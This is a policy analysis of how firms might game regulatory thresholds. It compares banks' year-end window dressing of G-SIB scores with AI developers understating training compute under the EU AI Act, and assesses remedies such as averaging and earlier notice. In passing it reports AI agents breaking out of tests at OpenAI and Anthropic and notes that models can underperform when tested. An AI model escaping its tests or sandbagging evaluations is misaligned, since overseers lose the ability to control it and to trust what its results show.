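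Erben and colleagues describe an easier check, which is to ask the provider for both a hardware estimate and a 6 × P × D estimate and compare them. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and the study's threshold for an implausible difference is a factor of ten. A provider that reported half its true compute might therefore pass. A dishonest provider could also adjust both sets of inputs to match, and Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a provider's own figures can't reliably detect fraud.

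A regulator can still look for inconsistent assumptions. If a company assumed 45% utilisation when it budgeted for its chips and 35% when it estimated its compute for the Commission, it should be able to explain the difference.

A regulator can use benchmark scores without the provider's cooperation to identify and investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. But efficient training or distillation can also produce unusually high scores, and outside estimates of compute are rough. Epoch AI's "confident" estimates can be wrong by a factor of three, so an estimate shows whether a model is above the 10^25 FLOP threshold only if it is below about 0.33 × 10^25 or above 3 × 10^25.

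Researchers have proposed building the check into the hardware for high assurance. In a 2023 design by Shavit, described by Erben and colleagues, AI chips would log their own activity, inspectors would regularly examine the logs, and authorities would track chips through the supply chain so that none went missing. The technology did not exist when Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025, and the scheme would need chipmakers, cloud suppliers and governments around the world to take part. The proposal for detecting divided runs from cloud records is also untested. Research on verification so far consists mostly of designs, with little evidence on how often they would detect a false report.

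None of these methods reveals what the developer believed, which distinguishes a false report from a favourable estimate. An employee might be able to reveal it. The EU's rules protecting whistleblowers cover breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office has opened a reporting tool. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese business news report, describes the tool as a secure and confidential channel for people who work with AI providers. The Office has also opened a channel for companies that build on a provider's model, but these companies would rarely know how the model was trained.

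### What the Commission can do

The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes or a recall, and impose fines. Stan notes that these powers apply wherever the provider has its headquarters, and that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information. The Act also allows fines for incorrect or misleading answers. These fines matter for providers below the threshold, who must put a figure on record if the Commission asks directly about their compute.

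Evaluations are less useful for checking a compute report because they measure a model's capabilities rather than its training compute. But they can make the report less important, since the Commission can designate a capable model at any level of compute.

The unit using these powers is short of staff. It had 36 people in July, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Epoch AI had counted 33 models over the threshold a year earlier, and compute figures are only a small part of what the unit has to examine. To check for underreporting, it also has to look at models just below the threshold, which nobody has declared. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement.

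### Why bank reports are easier to check

Bank supervisors have much better records. Outside auditors examine a bank's annual accounts, which cover many of the balances behind its G-SIB score. Supervisors also collect transaction data, including the daily records of individual trades that Bassi and colleagues used to track euro area repos. Every repo and derivative has a second party, often another bank that reports its own side. If one bank left out a large contract, the two banks' records would disagree.

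The AI Office can't easily confirm how much compute a developer used for training. Unless the developer rents its chips, no second party is involved in the run, and no established profession audits compute totals. The AI rule does use a better measure than the bank rules, because a developer can't temporarily reduce a cumulative total. Bank figures are reliable for the reporting date, but they can mislead because banks can shrink their balance sheets for that day.

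The studies of window dressing reveal little about how often AI developers would report falsely, because the banks reported a temporary position and the researchers relied on those reports being accurate. They do show that some firms will go to considerable trouble to stay below a cutoff. That is a reason to expect developers to choose favourable estimates when their training compute is near 10^25 FLOP, but lying to a regulator is a more serious step and carries larger penalties.

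### Penalties for not notifying

A provider that fails to notify risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, which is the maximum under the Act. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. Because the systemic-risk duties are backdated in such cases, the provider may also have broken those.

These maximum fines are large compared with the estimated €1 million cost of compliance. A small provider that expected the full €15 million fine would save money on average by hiding a model only if the chance of being caught were below about 7%. If compliance costs €10 million, that figure rises to 67%, and the deterrent is much weaker. The actual fine may also be lower than the maximum, because under its guidelines the European Commission may reduce it for a provider that has carried out commitments under the code of practice.

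The Commission first used its enforcement powers in August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, writes that the Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the systemic-risk criteria. That check should include a compute estimate, but neither source mentions a dispute over such an estimate.

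The most advanced cases concern the AI agents that broke out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January. In early December, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent the two companies requests for information and was assessing their replies. There is no publicly reported fine for failing to notify and no public case about an understated compute total.

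Many of the models near the threshold do not have to comply fully with the Act yet. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance, and most of the models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list are in that group.

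## Which AI measures are hardest to manipulate?

American G-SIBs could lower their scores in several ways each December, and they mostly used the easiest, which was cutting notional OTC derivatives. Total exposures carry three times the weight of these derivatives, so for a bank with equal shares of both, a 4.5% cut in exposures lowers the score as much as a 13.4% cut in derivatives. Yet Berry and colleagues found that derivatives fell by 13.4% while exposures barely changed. Hard-to-value assets have the same weight as derivatives, but a bank that sells them in a hurry gets a poor price. The study estimated that these assets rose by 3.3%, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

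Banks therefore seem to care less about how much an indicator counts than about how easily they can move it. Four questions help to judge an AI measure in the same way:

- What does it cost the company to lower the measure?
- How fast can the company reverse the change?
- Does an outsider hold the same data?
- How closely does the measure follow the risk?

Derivatives do badly on cost, speed and risk, but they do well on outside data because the other party to each contract keeps its own record. That may be why banks shrank their derivatives instead of misreporting them.

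Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists what the Commission must consider when it designates a model individually. Besides training compute, the list includes the number of parameters, benchmark results, and the numbers of registered business users and end users. Regulators can also assess the developer rather than the model, using its revenue, research spending, or the chips it owns or rents. California and New York already use revenue to decide which frontier developers have heavier duties.

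### Training compute, as models get more efficient

A developer close to a threshold can lower its training compute fairly easily, but any compute it later restores counts toward the same total. Cloud suppliers hold some of the data, but not enough to settle close cases.

The link between compute and risk is less stable. If better algorithms double the effective compute budget every nine months, as estimates cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggest, developers need about 2.5 times less compute each year for the same capability. Meanwhile, the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year. These two trends pull a threshold in opposite directions:

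| Goal of the threshold | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover a fixed level of capability | 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Cover only models as close to the largest as today | 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 |

After two years, the two thresholds differ by a factor of about 160. A regulator that leaves the number at 10^25 gets neither result.

Erben and colleagues recommend the second goal, using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and leaving the Commission to designate smaller models with worrying capabilities individually. They were partly replying to the researcher Sara Hooker, who argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and capability was becoming unpredictable and that small models often outperform larger ones. Their reply works only if the Commission finds those small models. As training gets more efficient, more small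 models will reach capabilities that only the largest had when legislators chose the compute threshold.

A yearly average also hides sudden jumps. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Reasoning training and tool access can also improve a model sharply with little or no extra training compute.

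Even so, Epoch AI expects new frontier capabilities to keep appearing first in the models with the most compute. A high compute total is therefore a good reason to examine a model, though models with low totals may need examining too.

### The number of parameters

Developers can reduce the parameter count without reducing compute. Suppose a developer halves the 100-billion-parameter model to 50 billion and trains it on 30 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. The compute is still 9 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula 6 × P × D. The test loss rises by only about 0.3% by the Chinchilla equation, and the smaller model costs half as much to run. Many developers would make this change for the savings alone, if they had enough text.

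The count is also ambiguous for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion per token but has many times that number in total, and Annex XIII doesn't specify which figure to use.

Developers can't easily change the number of parameters after training, and anyone can count them if the weights are public. For a closed model, outsiders usually have to rely on the developer's count. But even an accurate count wouldn't help much in judging capability, since a 50-billion-parameter model can be almost as capable as one twice its size.

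### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. It directly measures what a model can do, so it should track risk more closely than compute or size does. However, developers also use benchmark scores to win customers and investors, so they have had years of practice at raising them.

A developer can get a better score by taking a test many times and publishing the best result. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which members of the public compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models, and found that the organizers let a few companies test unreleased versions privately and withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before releasing Llama 4.

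If all 27 versions were equally good and chance moved each measured score by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. In practice the versions differ, so part of the gain is real. But the organizers did not guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use.

Singh and colleagues also trained a model on different amounts of Arena data. When Arena data's share of the training data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has an interest in the outcome because its own models are on the leaderboard. The experiment still shows how much a model can gain from training on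 questions similar to those in the test.

A model can gain even more if its training data includes the test questions themselves. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models (models that have had only pre-training) from Chinese companies on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a new question, and let it keep writing after it answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test and their correct answers, none of which were in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base even reproduced a typo from one of the original tasks.

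The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and the official answer. They then recalculated the scores with every leaked question marked wrong:

| Base model | Share of HumanEval (a programming test) leaked | Average score as measured | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
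| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

The adjustment moves ERNIE from first place to last. This is harsh, because the model could probably have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them, so its true ability likely lies between the two averages. If the legal threshold were an average of 75, ERNIE would fall in the class on its measured score but not on its adjusted one.

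*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports similar problems in models that have had further training. On 89 programming tasks, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the originals but only 68.0% after researchers slightly changed the requirements or the starting code. On another benchmark, the researchers asked it to list its instructions for a task to write music in the style of Bach. It gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests checked, which the instructions did not mention. With this kind of prompt, the model stated apparent hidden rules in 34 of 66 tasks, compared with six for its predecessor. An automatic judge made these counts, so they are less certain than the word-for-word matches in the base models.

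Leaks can also be accidental. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks drawn from real problems that people fixed in public software, and those fixes are widely available online. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that all of them could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) gave models only a task's identifier and a few details of the problem. Every model it tested showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks and could recall parts of the fix or its tests on more than 18%.

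Benchmarks can also underestimate a model. OpenAI audited 138 of the tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), such as tests that reject correct solutions. Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. If none of them can be solved fairly, a model that has never seen the answers can score at most about 84%. A legal threshold of 85% would then mainly identify models that had memorized answers.

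OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A threshold of 50% would have covered no model at the start of that period, and the best models were far above it by the end. Benchmark thresholds can therefore go out of date even faster than compute thresholds.

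Most of this evidence concerns scores that are too high, but a developer trying to avoid designation wants a low score. Commercial pressure to score well partly protects a benchmark threshold, because a company that advertises a high score will struggle to persuade a regulator that its model is weak. The company can still argue, perhaps correctly, that leaked questions inflated the score. Models can also underperform when tested, so a low score is weaker evidence of a model's ability than a high one.

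Benchmark scores are easier to check independently than compute, because a regulator with access to the model can run the test itself, while nobody can repeat a training run just to count the compute. But as Erben and colleagues note, a regulator can test a model only after the developer has built it, and scores change with the wording of the questions and how much effort the tester makes. They suggest combining many benchmarks into one score, which would make each leaked test matter less. Most public benchmarks cover general skills such as programming and mathematics, so a regulator worried about biological weapons would need more specific tests.

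### Business users and end users

Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. This presumption alone doesn't designate the model, because market impact is only one of the criteria the Commission considers. The annex also lists the number of registered end users, but sets no threshold for it.

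The EU has more experience with user thresholds for online platforms. Under its Digital Services Act, a platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU has extra duties, such as assessing and reducing the systemic risks of its service. Companies report their own numbers. They must update them every six months, according to an official answer published by the European Parliament.

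The German fashion retailer Zalando said that only about 30 million people counted as users of its platform, while the Commission put the figure at more than 83 million. They disagreed about which visitors to count, since the law covers the part of the site where other companies sell their goods but not Zalando's own sales. Zalando based its estimate on the value of those companies' sales. According to the General Court of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025), Zalando could not separate visitors who had seen other sellers' products from those who had not, so the Commission could count everyone.

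MLex's *Zalando to challenge EU court ruling upholding VLOP status under DSA* (2025) reports that Zalando said it would appeal, arguing that the method for counting users was still unclear. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that the Commission had not published an explanation of how it calculated user numbers almost two years after the first designations, which supports Zalando's argument. A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025) notes that Amazon and the companies behind Pornhub and Stripchat have also challenged their designations.

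The dispute over Telegram, a messaging service, was about whether its user count was accurate. In February 2024, it reported 41 million users in the EU, 9% below the threshold. Engadget's *EU officials believe Telegram lied about user numbers to skirt regulation* reports that the Commission's research center then tried to work out the true figure. In its next update, Telegram gave no number and said only that it had "significantly fewer than 45 million" users, according to The European Conservative's *Telegram Facing Greater Scrutiny from Brussels*. The Commission asked for a precise figure. None of this proves that Telegram's count was false, since outsiders would see the same thing if it really had 41 million users.

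Other services also don't report an exact number. Discord (2026), a chat service, says only that its EU user count is "well below 45 million". A statement like this makes a bunching test impossible.

The result also depends on which part of a service counts. The European Commission designated WhatsApp a very large online platform in January 2026 because of Channels, its feature for broadcasting to large audiences (Lacourt, 2026, *European Commission designates Whatsapp as a VLOP under the DSA*).

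Not every company close to the threshold disputes its user count. The European Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in August 2026 after the services declared that they had reached the threshold (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Roblox declared 46.6 million users, less than 4% above the threshold (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). Given how much room for interpretation Zalando found in the definition, Roblox could probably have argued for a lower figure.

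Counting the users of an AI model is harder than counting those of a website. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues propose counting how many people send more than a set number of requests to a particular model within a set period, such as a month (*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, 2025). A provider can easily do this for a chatbot with registered accounts. But many companies build a model into their own products through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. Each such company may look like one user to the model's provider, even if it serves a million people. The researchers would therefore also require these companies to report their users, and they accept that some people would be counted twice.

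Outsiders have no good substitute for these reports. Röttger and colleagues reject public figures such as downloads and social media mentions, partly because companies could easily inflate or depress them and partly because they don't show how many people use a model. Surveys don't work either, since most chatbot users don't know which model and version they are using.

A provider loses revenue when it turns customers away, but it may be able to change how they are counted at no cost. A provider with several models can change which one answers by default, which moves millions of people from one model's count to another's. The motive would be hard to prove because providers update their models all the time for ordinary reasons.

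User numbers track some risks well and others badly. Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned with bias. A chatbot that slants its answers on a political question does little harm to one user, but it could influence an election if tens of millions of people rely on it, even when its model is far from the most advanced. The number of users matters much less for help with weapons or cyberattacks, because one capable user may be enough to cause serious harm. The study describes harms from wide use as less severe but almost certainly already happening.

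### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Epoch AI suggests that regulators could set rules for organizations, which would avoid having to define exactly which compute counts. Many difficult questions under the EU rules would then matter much less, such as whether two models behind a chatbot count separately, whether a distilled student is a new model, or whether a developer ever sells the teacher. Some duties also suit a company better than a model, since a developer protects all its models with much the same security and needs only one system for reporting incidents.

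The main objection is that a small company can build a dangerous model. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP of training costs about $7 million, and another that the price of a FLOP falls by a factor of 1.35 a year. If developers also need 2.5 times less compute each year for the same capability, training an equally capable model would cost about $2 million after a year and $600,000 after two. These figures exclude salaries and failed experiments. Even so, a start-up with hardly any sales could soon afford to train a model that only large companies could have built when the EU chose its threshold.

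A company-level rule can also cover companies that pose almost no systemic risk, such as a large retailer that has high revenue and trains a small model to write product descriptions. The objections to company-level rules apply to some measures more than others.

Revenue is expensive to lower. A developer expecting revenue of $510 million would have to turn away $10 million of sales to get down to California's threshold of $500 million. If it keeps 60 cents of each dollar after the direct costs of the service, it would lose $6 million in profit, and some of the customers may never come back. Revenue is counted over a whole year, so moving a few invoices from December to January has a limited effect and adds those sales to the next year's total. Customers, auditors and tax authorities also hold records that could expose a false figure. Most companies would also rather show investors higher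 revenue. A revenue test still needs to cover the whole corporate group, or a developer could put its sales in one company and its training in another.

Research spending tracks the risk more closely than revenue does, because a start-up has to pay for training even if it has no customers. Actually cutting that spending also slows the company down. But research spending is harder to define than revenue, because the same engineers may both improve a model and keep it running for customers. Erben and colleagues raise a similar problem with thresholds based on training cost, where it is unclear whether to include salaries and experiments. Auditors can confirm a company's total spending more easily than the share that went to research. In countries that offer tax breaks for research, a company that reports high research spending to the tax office can't easily report low spending to an AI regulator.

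Training requires chips, which other companies have to sell or rent out. President Biden's revoked order required companies to report computing clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100 chips. At 40% utilization, such a cluster performs 10^25 operations, the EU threshold, in less than three days. About 3,200 H100s can do the same in three months, so a limit meant to detect anyone able to cross the EU threshold would have to be some 30 times lower. This lower limit would also cover many companies that use their chips for other purposes, such as answering customers' questions or doing scientific research.

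A developer that owns its chips can't get rid of them quickly without disrupting its business, but one that rents them can let a contract lapse and sign a new one later. If a law counted the chips under a company's control on 31 December, developers could use short rental contracts to lower their count temporarily, as banks do with derivatives. Chipmakers' sales records and cloud suppliers' bills would show developers' actual chip use over the year, if the regulator could get those records from abroad.

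### Hard to move, or close to the risk

The measures that are hardest to manipulate tend to be only loosely related to the risk. Revenue is hard to manipulate because it depends on thousands of customers who want the product and keep their own records, but it doesn't show whether a model can help someone attack a power grid. A capability test can show that, but the developer can influence the result by choosing the training data and which version of the model to submit.

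The table applies the four questions to each measure, with the hardest to manipulate first.

| Measure | Cost of lowering it | Speed of reversal | Outsiders with the same data | Link to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | High | Slow | Customers, auditors, tax authorities | Loose |
| Chips owned or rented | High if owned, lower if rented | Slow if owned, fast if rented | Chipmakers, cloud suppliers | Moderate, as a sign of what a company could train |
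| Research spending | High to cut, low to relabel | Slow to cut, fast to relabel | Auditors, mainly for total spending | Moderate |
| Training compute | Low near a threshold | Can't fall once used | Cloud suppliers, in part | Moderate, and weakening |
| Business and end users | High to turn away, low to redefine | Fast between models | Few | Close for harms from wide use, loose for dangerous capabilities |
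| Benchmark scores | Low | Fast | Regulators, if they run the test | Close, if the tests are relevant and unseen |
| Parameters | Low, and may save money | Slow, as it takes new training | Anyone, if the weights are public | Loose |

Some of these positions are debatable. Chips would drop below research spending if most developers rented them on short contracts. Compute ranks above user counts mainly because the EU has detailed rules for counting compute but is still in dispute with Zalando over who counts as a user. Benchmark scores would move up several places if regulators used only their own secret tests. Parameter count comes last because developers have good commercial reasons to reduce it and lose little capability when they do.

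This order changes with the goal. If a regulator wants to find out about a powerful model before it exists, compute is the best measure, followed by chips, because developers have to plan both in advance. Benchmark scores come too late, and revenue may come years later. Compute's weaker link to risk matters less here, because the regulator only needs to know where to look.

Regulators should rely first on capability tests when deciding whether a particular model is dangerous, as long as the developer hasn't seen the questions, even though these tests are easy to influence. Compute is useful for choosing which models to test, and revenue is irrelevant. For harms that grow with a chatbot's audience, regulators should rely first on user counts, though they would have to put up with disputes over definitions.

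If the goal is to spare small companies the cost of compliance, revenue is the best measure. But a revenue threshold on its own would also exempt the start-up with the $600,000 model.

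## Which rules reduce gaming, and what do they cost?

A bank that shrinks for a few days in December gets a lower surcharge because regulators look at most of its books on only one day. The simplest remedy is to look at them on more days.

### Averaging over the year

Suppose a bank's G-SIB score is 240 for eleven months and 225 in December. Measured at year-end, the bank scores 225 and falls in bucket 1, with a surcharge of 1.0%. Measured as an average over the year, it scores (11 × 240 + 225) ÷ 12 = 238.75 and falls in bucket 2, with a surcharge of 1.5%. To get the average down to 229 by shrinking in December alone, the bank would need a score of 108 that month, less than half its usual score. It could also keep its score 11 points lower all year, but that would require actually shrinking the bank.

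The number of dates in the average matters. The next table shows the score of a bank that is normally at 240 and drops to 225 for five business days at a time, assuming a year of 250 business days and no change in other banks' figures.

| Measurement rule | Dips at year-end only | Dips at every quarter-end | Dips at every month-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year-end value | 225 | 225 | 225 |
| Average of 4 quarter-ends | 236.25 | 225 | 225 |
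| Average of 12 month-ends | 238.75 | 235 | 225 |
| Average of all business days | 239.7 | 238.8 | 236.4 |

An average of quarter-ends works against a bank that temporarily shrinks its balance sheet once a year, but not against one willing to do so every quarter. The euro area banks that Bassi and colleagues studied already cut their repos at every quarter-end. A daily average counts every day equally, so a bank gains nothing from timing its cuts.

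Banks seem to respond to how their leverage is measured. Some countries measure it at quarter-end and others use daily averages. Aldasoro and co-authors (2022) compared banks under the two rules and found that those measured at quarter-end pulled back more around reporting dates. The two groups come from different countries, so the rule may not be the only difference between them.

The American figures fit this pattern. The G-SIBs' derivatives fall at year-end, while their exposures, which they mostly report as averages of daily figures, barely move. But derivatives are also easier to cut, which may explain some of the difference.

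### From disclosure to averaging

The Basel Committee began with disclosure, deciding in June 2019 that internationally active banks should publish a second leverage ratio, based on average daily repo balances, next to the quarter-end one. Investors and supervisors can then see how far a bank's repos dip at the reporting date, but only the quarter-end ratio has to meet the requirement.

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024), a consultation paper, went further and proposed basing the G-SIB score on averages. It asked for views on averaging daily, month-end or quarter-end values, and favored daily values because they would remove the incentive to window-dress. Banks would still report once a year, submitting the averages they had calculated and some lower-frequency figures for checking. The measures of payments, underwriting and trading volume would not change,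 because they already total a full year's activity.

The Committee was open to averaging some indicators less often, such as hard-to-value assets, but it warned that banks might then move their window dressing to those indicators. It also considered requiring daily averages only from G-SIBs and banks near the 130-point threshold.

On 16 October 2026, the Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments against window dressing and opened a consultation on the wider G-SIB method. The 2024 paper had planned a trial year from January 2026, in which banks would report both year-end and average values and supervisors would use their judgment where the two differed materially. The final text came too late for the trial to run as planned.

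The US Federal Reserve made its own proposal in 2023, with daily averaging and narrower buckets, and has since withdrawn it. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a new proposal from March, keeps both ideas but asks for less daily data:

| Average of daily values | Average of month-end values |
|---|---|
| Notional OTC derivatives | Hard-to-value (Level 3) assets |
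| Trading and available-for-sale securities | Assets under custody |
| Assets and liabilities within the financial system (on the balance sheet) | Securities outstanding |
| | Claims and liabilities across borders |

The daily column contains items that a bank can change quickly and, for the most part, already tracks every day. The monthly column contains items that are hard to change on a particular date or laborious to calculate. For example, a bank may need to work out by hand who guarantees a foreign loan before it knows which country the claim belongs to.

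Only banks that are already G-SIBs would report these averages. Large banks below the G-SIB threshold would use the average of their four quarter-end reports, because the Federal Reserve considers them less able to produce daily figures and less tempted to manage them. That is true of most such banks, but a bank heading for 132 points would gain a lot by reporting 129, and could still do so by lowering its figures at each quarter-end.

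The proposal is not yet final. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, testified on 1 December 2026 that it expected to finish the surcharge rule shortly, but she gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

### Smaller steps

American G-SIBs calculate two scores, the Basel score and one called method 2, and must meet whichever surcharge is higher. Method 2 replaces the substitutability category with a measure of short-term borrowing, and converts most indicators into points at fixed rates instead of taking shares of a global total. *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, 2026) reports that six US banks face a higher surcharge under the domestic rules than under Basel's, and that the gap is the widest on record.

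The Federal Reserve has observed that method 2 scores tend to cluster near the top of a bucket, especially at year-end. It proposes to replace the 100-point buckets, where the surcharge rises by 0.5 percentage points from one bucket to the next, with 20-point buckets, where it would rise by 0.1 percentage points. For a bank with €600 billion of risk-weighted assets, a single point that pushes it into the next bucket would then raise its capital requirement by €0.6 billion instead of €3 billion.

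There would also be five times as many boundaries. If being over a boundary costs a bank a fifth as much, the zone from which banks trim is a fifth as wide, but there are five zones instead of one. About the same share of banks would therefore trim, but each would trim a fifth as much on average, so the total distortion would fall by about 80%.

This reasoning fails when shrinking costs almost nothing, as with compression. Any reduction in the score would then be worthwhile, even for a day and even on a perfectly smooth scale. Narrower buckets make the cutoffs less important, and averaging makes temporary reductions less useful, so the two reforms work better together than alone.

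Siedlarek and Wang found that banks bunched less after the 2019 change to the US asset cutoffs, and this is still the best evidence on smaller steps. The proposal keeps one large step, because a bank that reaches 130 points on the Basel score would still go from no surcharge to at least 1.0%.

### What the banks object to

Three financial industry associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, oppose daily and monthly averaging. In their *Consultation response* to the Basel Committee, they say that banks fill in the G-SIB template through quarterly processes, with data checks alongside. They argue that international groups could not simply run these processes every day and would have to rebuild them or use rough substitutes for some indicators. The associations prefer an average of quarter-ends, which most of the banks concerned can already produce.

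The cost argument is reasonable for hard-to-value assets, which a bank can't easily sell and buy back a few days later. It is weaker for derivatives, because American G-SIBs already keep or report daily data on them, according to the Federal Reserve. The alternative the associations propose would also still let a bank temporarily lower its figures on all four dates.

They also dispute the evidence. By their calculation, a bank must cut its total exposures by €51 billion or its notional derivatives by €916 billion to lose one point, and they conclude that window dressing is a remote possibility. But a bank with 6% of the derivatives market holds about €37 trillion of these contracts, so it would lose more than 5 points from a fall of the size seen in the United States.

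GFMA, IIF and ISDA also point out that the statistical model by Naylor and colleagues explains little of the variation in banks' derivatives. This is common with noisy data and doesn't by itself bias the estimated difference between banks near a cutoff and the rest. Two of the associations' other objections are stronger. The results for repos are weak, and the study covers only two items, while the reform covers most of the score.

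They also worry that daily averaging could discourage compression, which reduces operational risk. Averaging seems more likely to change when banks compress, because eliminating contracts in January would lower a bank's average for the year, while eliminating them in late December would barely affect it.

In the United States, much of the argument is about how high the surcharge should be. *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* (Campbell, Flowers and colleagues, 2026), published by the large banks' Financial Services Forum, argues that method 2's fixed rates push scores up as the economy grows. The Federal Reserve would correct the rates once by 20% and then index them every year, but the economy has grown by 91% in nominal terms since the calibration. The paper estimates that the average surcharge would fall from 2.7% to 2.3% under the proposal, and to 1.7% with a full correction.

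*Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley support a change to the measure of short-term borrowing, while JPMorganChase and Bank of America have raised concerns about it. A change meant to improve the measurement also moves costs from some banks to others, which gives companies a reason to argue about technical details that have little to do with gaming.

### Gradual duties for AI developers

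Averaging would do little to reduce gaming of an AI training rule. Total training compute never falls, so there is no temporary dip to smooth out. Averaging would help if a law instead counted the chips a company controls on 31 December. The EU's platform rules already use average monthly users.

Smaller steps transfer better from bank rules to AI thresholds. Suppose the systemic-risk duties cost €10 million per model and all begin at 10^25 FLOP. By the estimate used earlier for a €30 million training run, a developer that had planned to use up to about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP gains by stopping just below the threshold. If only a quarter of the cost began at 10^25 and the rest at higher totals, that limit would fall to about 1.4 × 10^25. Fewer developers would stop short of the later steps than the number of steps suggests, because cutting a larger run by a given percentage destroys more value.

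Gradual duties reduce the incentive to stop short of the threshold, split a model or choose a low estimate, because developers have less to gain by staying below the threshold. They don't help with a developer that would have distilled a model or trained more efficiently anyway.

Some duties are hard to divide. A developer can do a quarter of the testing, but it can't usefully protect a quarter of a model's weights from theft. If legislators moved the heavier duties to higher totals, models between the steps would get less scrutiny than they do now. If they added lighter duties below 10^25, more small companies would have paperwork. Each additional threshold also needs its own definition and can lead to disputes, though less money would depend on it.

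California's revenue test is another version of the same idea, as is Hacker and Holweg's proposal to simplify compliance for small firms. Dean Ball's objection to compute thresholds would apply to several thresholds as much as to one, since they would all go out of date as training becomes more efficient.

### Designation below the line

The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This power, like supervisors' power to move a bank into a higher bucket, works against the widest range of gaming, because the Commission doesn't have to show how the model got below the threshold. The same test applies whether the developer stopped training just short of the threshold, split the effort in two or distilled the model from another.

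The provider has no extra paperwork until the Commission looks into its model. Most of the work falls on the AI Office's small staff, who have to find a suitable model, test it and defend the decision. Even when a case succeeds, the duties don't begin for some months.

Discretion also makes the law less predictable. A start-up that has kept its training compute below 10^25 FLOP can't be sure that it is exempt, and investors may ask it to prepare for duties that never apply. Erben and colleagues' plan to have the Commission deal with smaller models individually has this drawback. Companies may also go to court, as Zalando did over a user count, and they would have more grounds to challenge a judgment about capabilities.

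Under the Basel Committee's plan for a trial year, supervisors were to use their judgment where a bank's year-end and average values differed materially, which both supervisor and bank could have seen in advance. The Commission could make its own discretion similarly predictable by announcing what leads it to examine a model, such as compute estimates that fall on both sides of the threshold, or test results close to those of models already in the class. Developers would then know when to expect questions, and the Office would have to justify its choice less often.

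### Notice from half the threshold

The law could require providers to send the Commission a short notice once a model's training compute reaches half the threshold, 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The notice would give the compute estimate, how the provider calculated it and the provider's plans for further training. Reaching this lower level would not trigger any of the systemic-risk duties.

Requiring notice at half the threshold works mainly against favorable estimates. A provider whose model is just over the threshold can use the 30% margin to report a total just under it. To avoid the notice as well, it would have to report less than half of the true total, which the margin doesn't allow. Notice from about 0.77 × 10^25 would be enough to cover the margin, but starting at half also allows for the larger differences that Erben and colleagues found between estimation methods.

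The notice would also cover both models in the chatbot whose 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is split equally between them, and the 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP model that three companies later modify in turn. It would miss the distilled student model, at 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Separate notice rules for distillation and later training would have to cover it.

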